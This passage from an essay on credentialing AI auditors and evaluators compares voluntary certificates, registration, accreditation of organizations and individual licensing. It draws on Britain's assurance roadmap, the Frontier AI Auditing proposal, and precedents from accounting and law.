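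Groves and colleagues recommend certificates in separate tracks, such as technical testing, risk management and law, so that people can add specialties during their careers. They want practitioners to work out which skills every auditor needs and which are specific to an industry or kind of system, and standards bodies to write general and specialized standards to match. They also want governments to pay for training and help smaller companies afford audits. Their other recommendations are that the field build an ethical culture, support audits of organizations that use AI as well as those that develop it, and show clients how audits serve their business. Showing clients the business benefit is practical where no law requires an audit, but it is in tension with the other recommendations, because a client who buys an audit to increase sales won't want to hear that the product should stay off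 the market.

### The certificates already on sale

The IAPP's certificate, the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional, is probably the best known. The exam has 100 multiple-choice questions on how AI works, the laws and frameworks that apply to it, and how an organization should manage its development and use. It costs several hundred dollars, and candidates don't need a degree or any experience. Our evaluator could take it next month, but it wouldn't require her to test a model. Groves and colleagues describe the IAPP's training as aimed mainly at staff who manage AI inside an organization, and a knowledge test may be suitable for those staff.

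ISACA, an association for people who audit computer systems, sells a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit. Only people who already hold certain auditing credentials, including ISACA's own, can earn it. This requirement makes sense if AI auditing is a branch of auditing, but it excludes our evaluator however well she tests models. BABL AI and ForHumanity each certify auditors who complete their own training programs. BABL AI also sells audits, so it trains some of its future competitors and decides which of them to certify.

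None of these sellers appears to have published evidence that people who hold its certificate do better work than people who don't. Exam providers usually ask practitioners what the job involves and write questions to match. This makes the questions relevant, but a person can know the right steps and still carry them out badly. Tests of job knowledge predict performance moderately well in other occupations, so these exams may be useful, but employers have no way to tell how useful they are.

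Customers may also read too much into the word "certified." Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools need a certificate before they can go on the market.

### Britain's plan

The British government has chosen voluntary certification over licensing. In September 2025 its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a roadmap for AI assurance by outside firms. The department proposed to convene professional bodies, standards organizations and others to write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills auditors need. These could later support a certificate or a register. The department also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

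By late 2026 the plan does not appear to have produced a certificate that anyone can earn. That may be the right order, since an examiner first needs to know which skills to test. But staff at AI assurance firms can already buy a private certificate, and Groves and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 500 companies that offer AI assurance goods or services in Britain, about 80 of them specialists. Once thousands of people hold a private certificate, the official scheme will be under pressure to accept it, whether or not it predicts good work.

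### Who would run the scheme?

Sharma accepts that licensing boards can end up protecting their own members, and notes that cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But she is too quick to dismiss much of the case against licensing as anecdotes about outliers, given the large studies of US states and home repairs discussed earlier.

Her safeguards are sensible on the whole. The board would include members of the public and have equal numbers of practitioners and non-practitioners. A separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could enforce the standards, because medical boards are short of money and staff and tend to be lenient with doctors.

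Antitrust law looks like a weaker safeguard against AI engineers using a licensing board to shut out competitors than Sharma suggests. She relies on rulings like the US Supreme Court's in 2015, which let the FTC pursue North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practicing dentists, for driving cheaper teeth-whitening providers out of business. But that case concerned a state board, and she wants a federal one. Federal antitrust law generally doesn't apply to the federal government, so a federal board would probably escape this check.

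*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regulating auditors instead of engineers. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron. The nonprofit would write standards for government approval, inspect auditors' work, fine them, and revoke their accreditation. It could pay more than the civil service, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. To check an audit, its inspectors might give a second auditor the same access as the first and see whether both reach the same conclusion.

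The accounting board's record shows why inspections matter. In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, licensed accountants had signed an opinion without gathering enough evidence to support it. The overall rate is probably lower, because the board picks many audits that look risky. Inspections can also be compromised. In 2018 US prosecutors charged former board employees and KPMG partners over leaks to the firm about which of its audits the board planned to inspect. Some of the employees had moved to KPMG, and another had hoped to get a job there.

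To limit capture, Brundage and colleagues would give many seats on the new body to people from outside the AI and auditing industries, fund it from several sources, and let more than one government appoint its members. Several of the paper's coauthors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well, but their employers would also be among the first to seek accreditation.

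They also propose credentials for individuals. A basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and people could add endorsements in subjects such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without a credential could still do technical analysis on an audit. This would let our evaluator work on audits, but the "circumscribed roles" Brundage and colleagues describe could become a permanent lower rank, like that of the hospital nurse who learned the doctor's work on the night shift.

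### Five designs compared

The table shows how the five main options do on the three tests for a credential. The answers are judgments based on other occupations, since no one has tried all five in AI safety and measured the results.

| Design | Does it identify competent people? | Does it improve the work? | Which competent people does it exclude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary certificate | Somewhat, depending on the exam | Only if buyers ask for it | Few, unless employers require it |
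| Enforceable code | No, it deals with conduct after entry | Perhaps, if someone investigates and punishes | Almost none at entry |
| Registration | No | Slightly, by making methods public | Almost none |
| Accreditation of organizations | It identifies capable teams, if inspectors repeat some of their work | Probably, if inspections continue | Small firms and people who work alone |
| Individual license | Somewhat, depending on the exam | Perhaps a lot if it stops serious errors, otherwise little | Anyone who can't meet the entry rules |

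Licensing, unlike certification, would force buyers who don't care about quality to hire licensed evaluators, and it would make a code of conduct enforceable because violators could lose the right to practice. These advantages matter when most of the people at risk aren't the evaluator's clients. Licensing wouldn't identify good evaluators any better, since a license and a certificate can use the same exam. The main argument against it is that the field is so small. If half of the roughly 100 people at specialist evaluation organizations failed a licensing exam or didn't take it, about 50 would be left to test every advanced model in the world, and developers could reasonably complain that the law had made compliance impossible.

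AI evaluation doesn't yet meet the 2013 cybersecurity report's standard of well-defined, stable work, which is another reason to avoid a general license for now. A narrower rule is easier to defend. It could require one licensed person to sign for each major release, as NiFhaolain and colleagues suggest, without requiring licenses for the rest of the team.

Accreditation of organizations suits AI safety work better than the other designs, because teams do most of the work and an inspector can rerun a team's tests. The main danger is cost. One interviewee in *Going pro?* complained that the European Union's audit rules for large online platforms were so demanding that the Big Four accounting firms had more or less taken over the market. A large accredited firm could then refuse to hire evaluators without degrees.

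### Keeping competent people in

The choice of exam matters most. Asking candidates to find errors planted in an evaluation would let those without a diploma show what they can do. Certificate sellers have reason to prefer multiple choice, which a computer can mark for almost nothing. If two examiners each spent three hours on a candidate at $100 an hour, marking would add $600 to the price. A government or foundation could cover that for 100 candidates a year for $60,000. Planting new errors for each session would also make leaked answers less useful. In 2022, the accounting firm EY agreed to pay $100 million after some of its auditors cheated on exams, including the ethics exam for their accounting license.

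If the scheme also requires experience, candidates need a way to get it without a degree. A few US states, including California and Virginia, let people qualify for the bar exam by studying under a practicing lawyer or judge instead of attending law school. An AI scheme could similarly accept two years of running evaluations under supervision. It would have to let candidates choose among many supervisors, or a handful of senior evaluators could keep out anyone they didn't like.

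Public pass rates would help outsiders notice if the organizers made the exam harder in order to keep competitors out. California publishes its bar results by type of law school, and separately for first-time and repeat takers. An AI exam could report results for candidates with and without degrees. There would be few candidates, though, so one bad year would prove little. If 18 of 30 pass, the long-run pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The organizers should also publish old exams so that outsiders can check whether the questions are relevant to the job.

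Certificates should also expire. British toxicologists renew their registration every five years, but that is too long if most of an evaluator's methods can change when a new kind of system appears. Whenever the examiners change the exam substantially, they could set a short test on the new methods and cancel the certificates of people who don't pass within a year. Requiring people to attend training courses would be easier to run, but it would mostly show that they had attended. Established evaluators should have to take the test too, including those who write it, because examiners are less likely to ask unimportant questions if they have to pass the test themselves.
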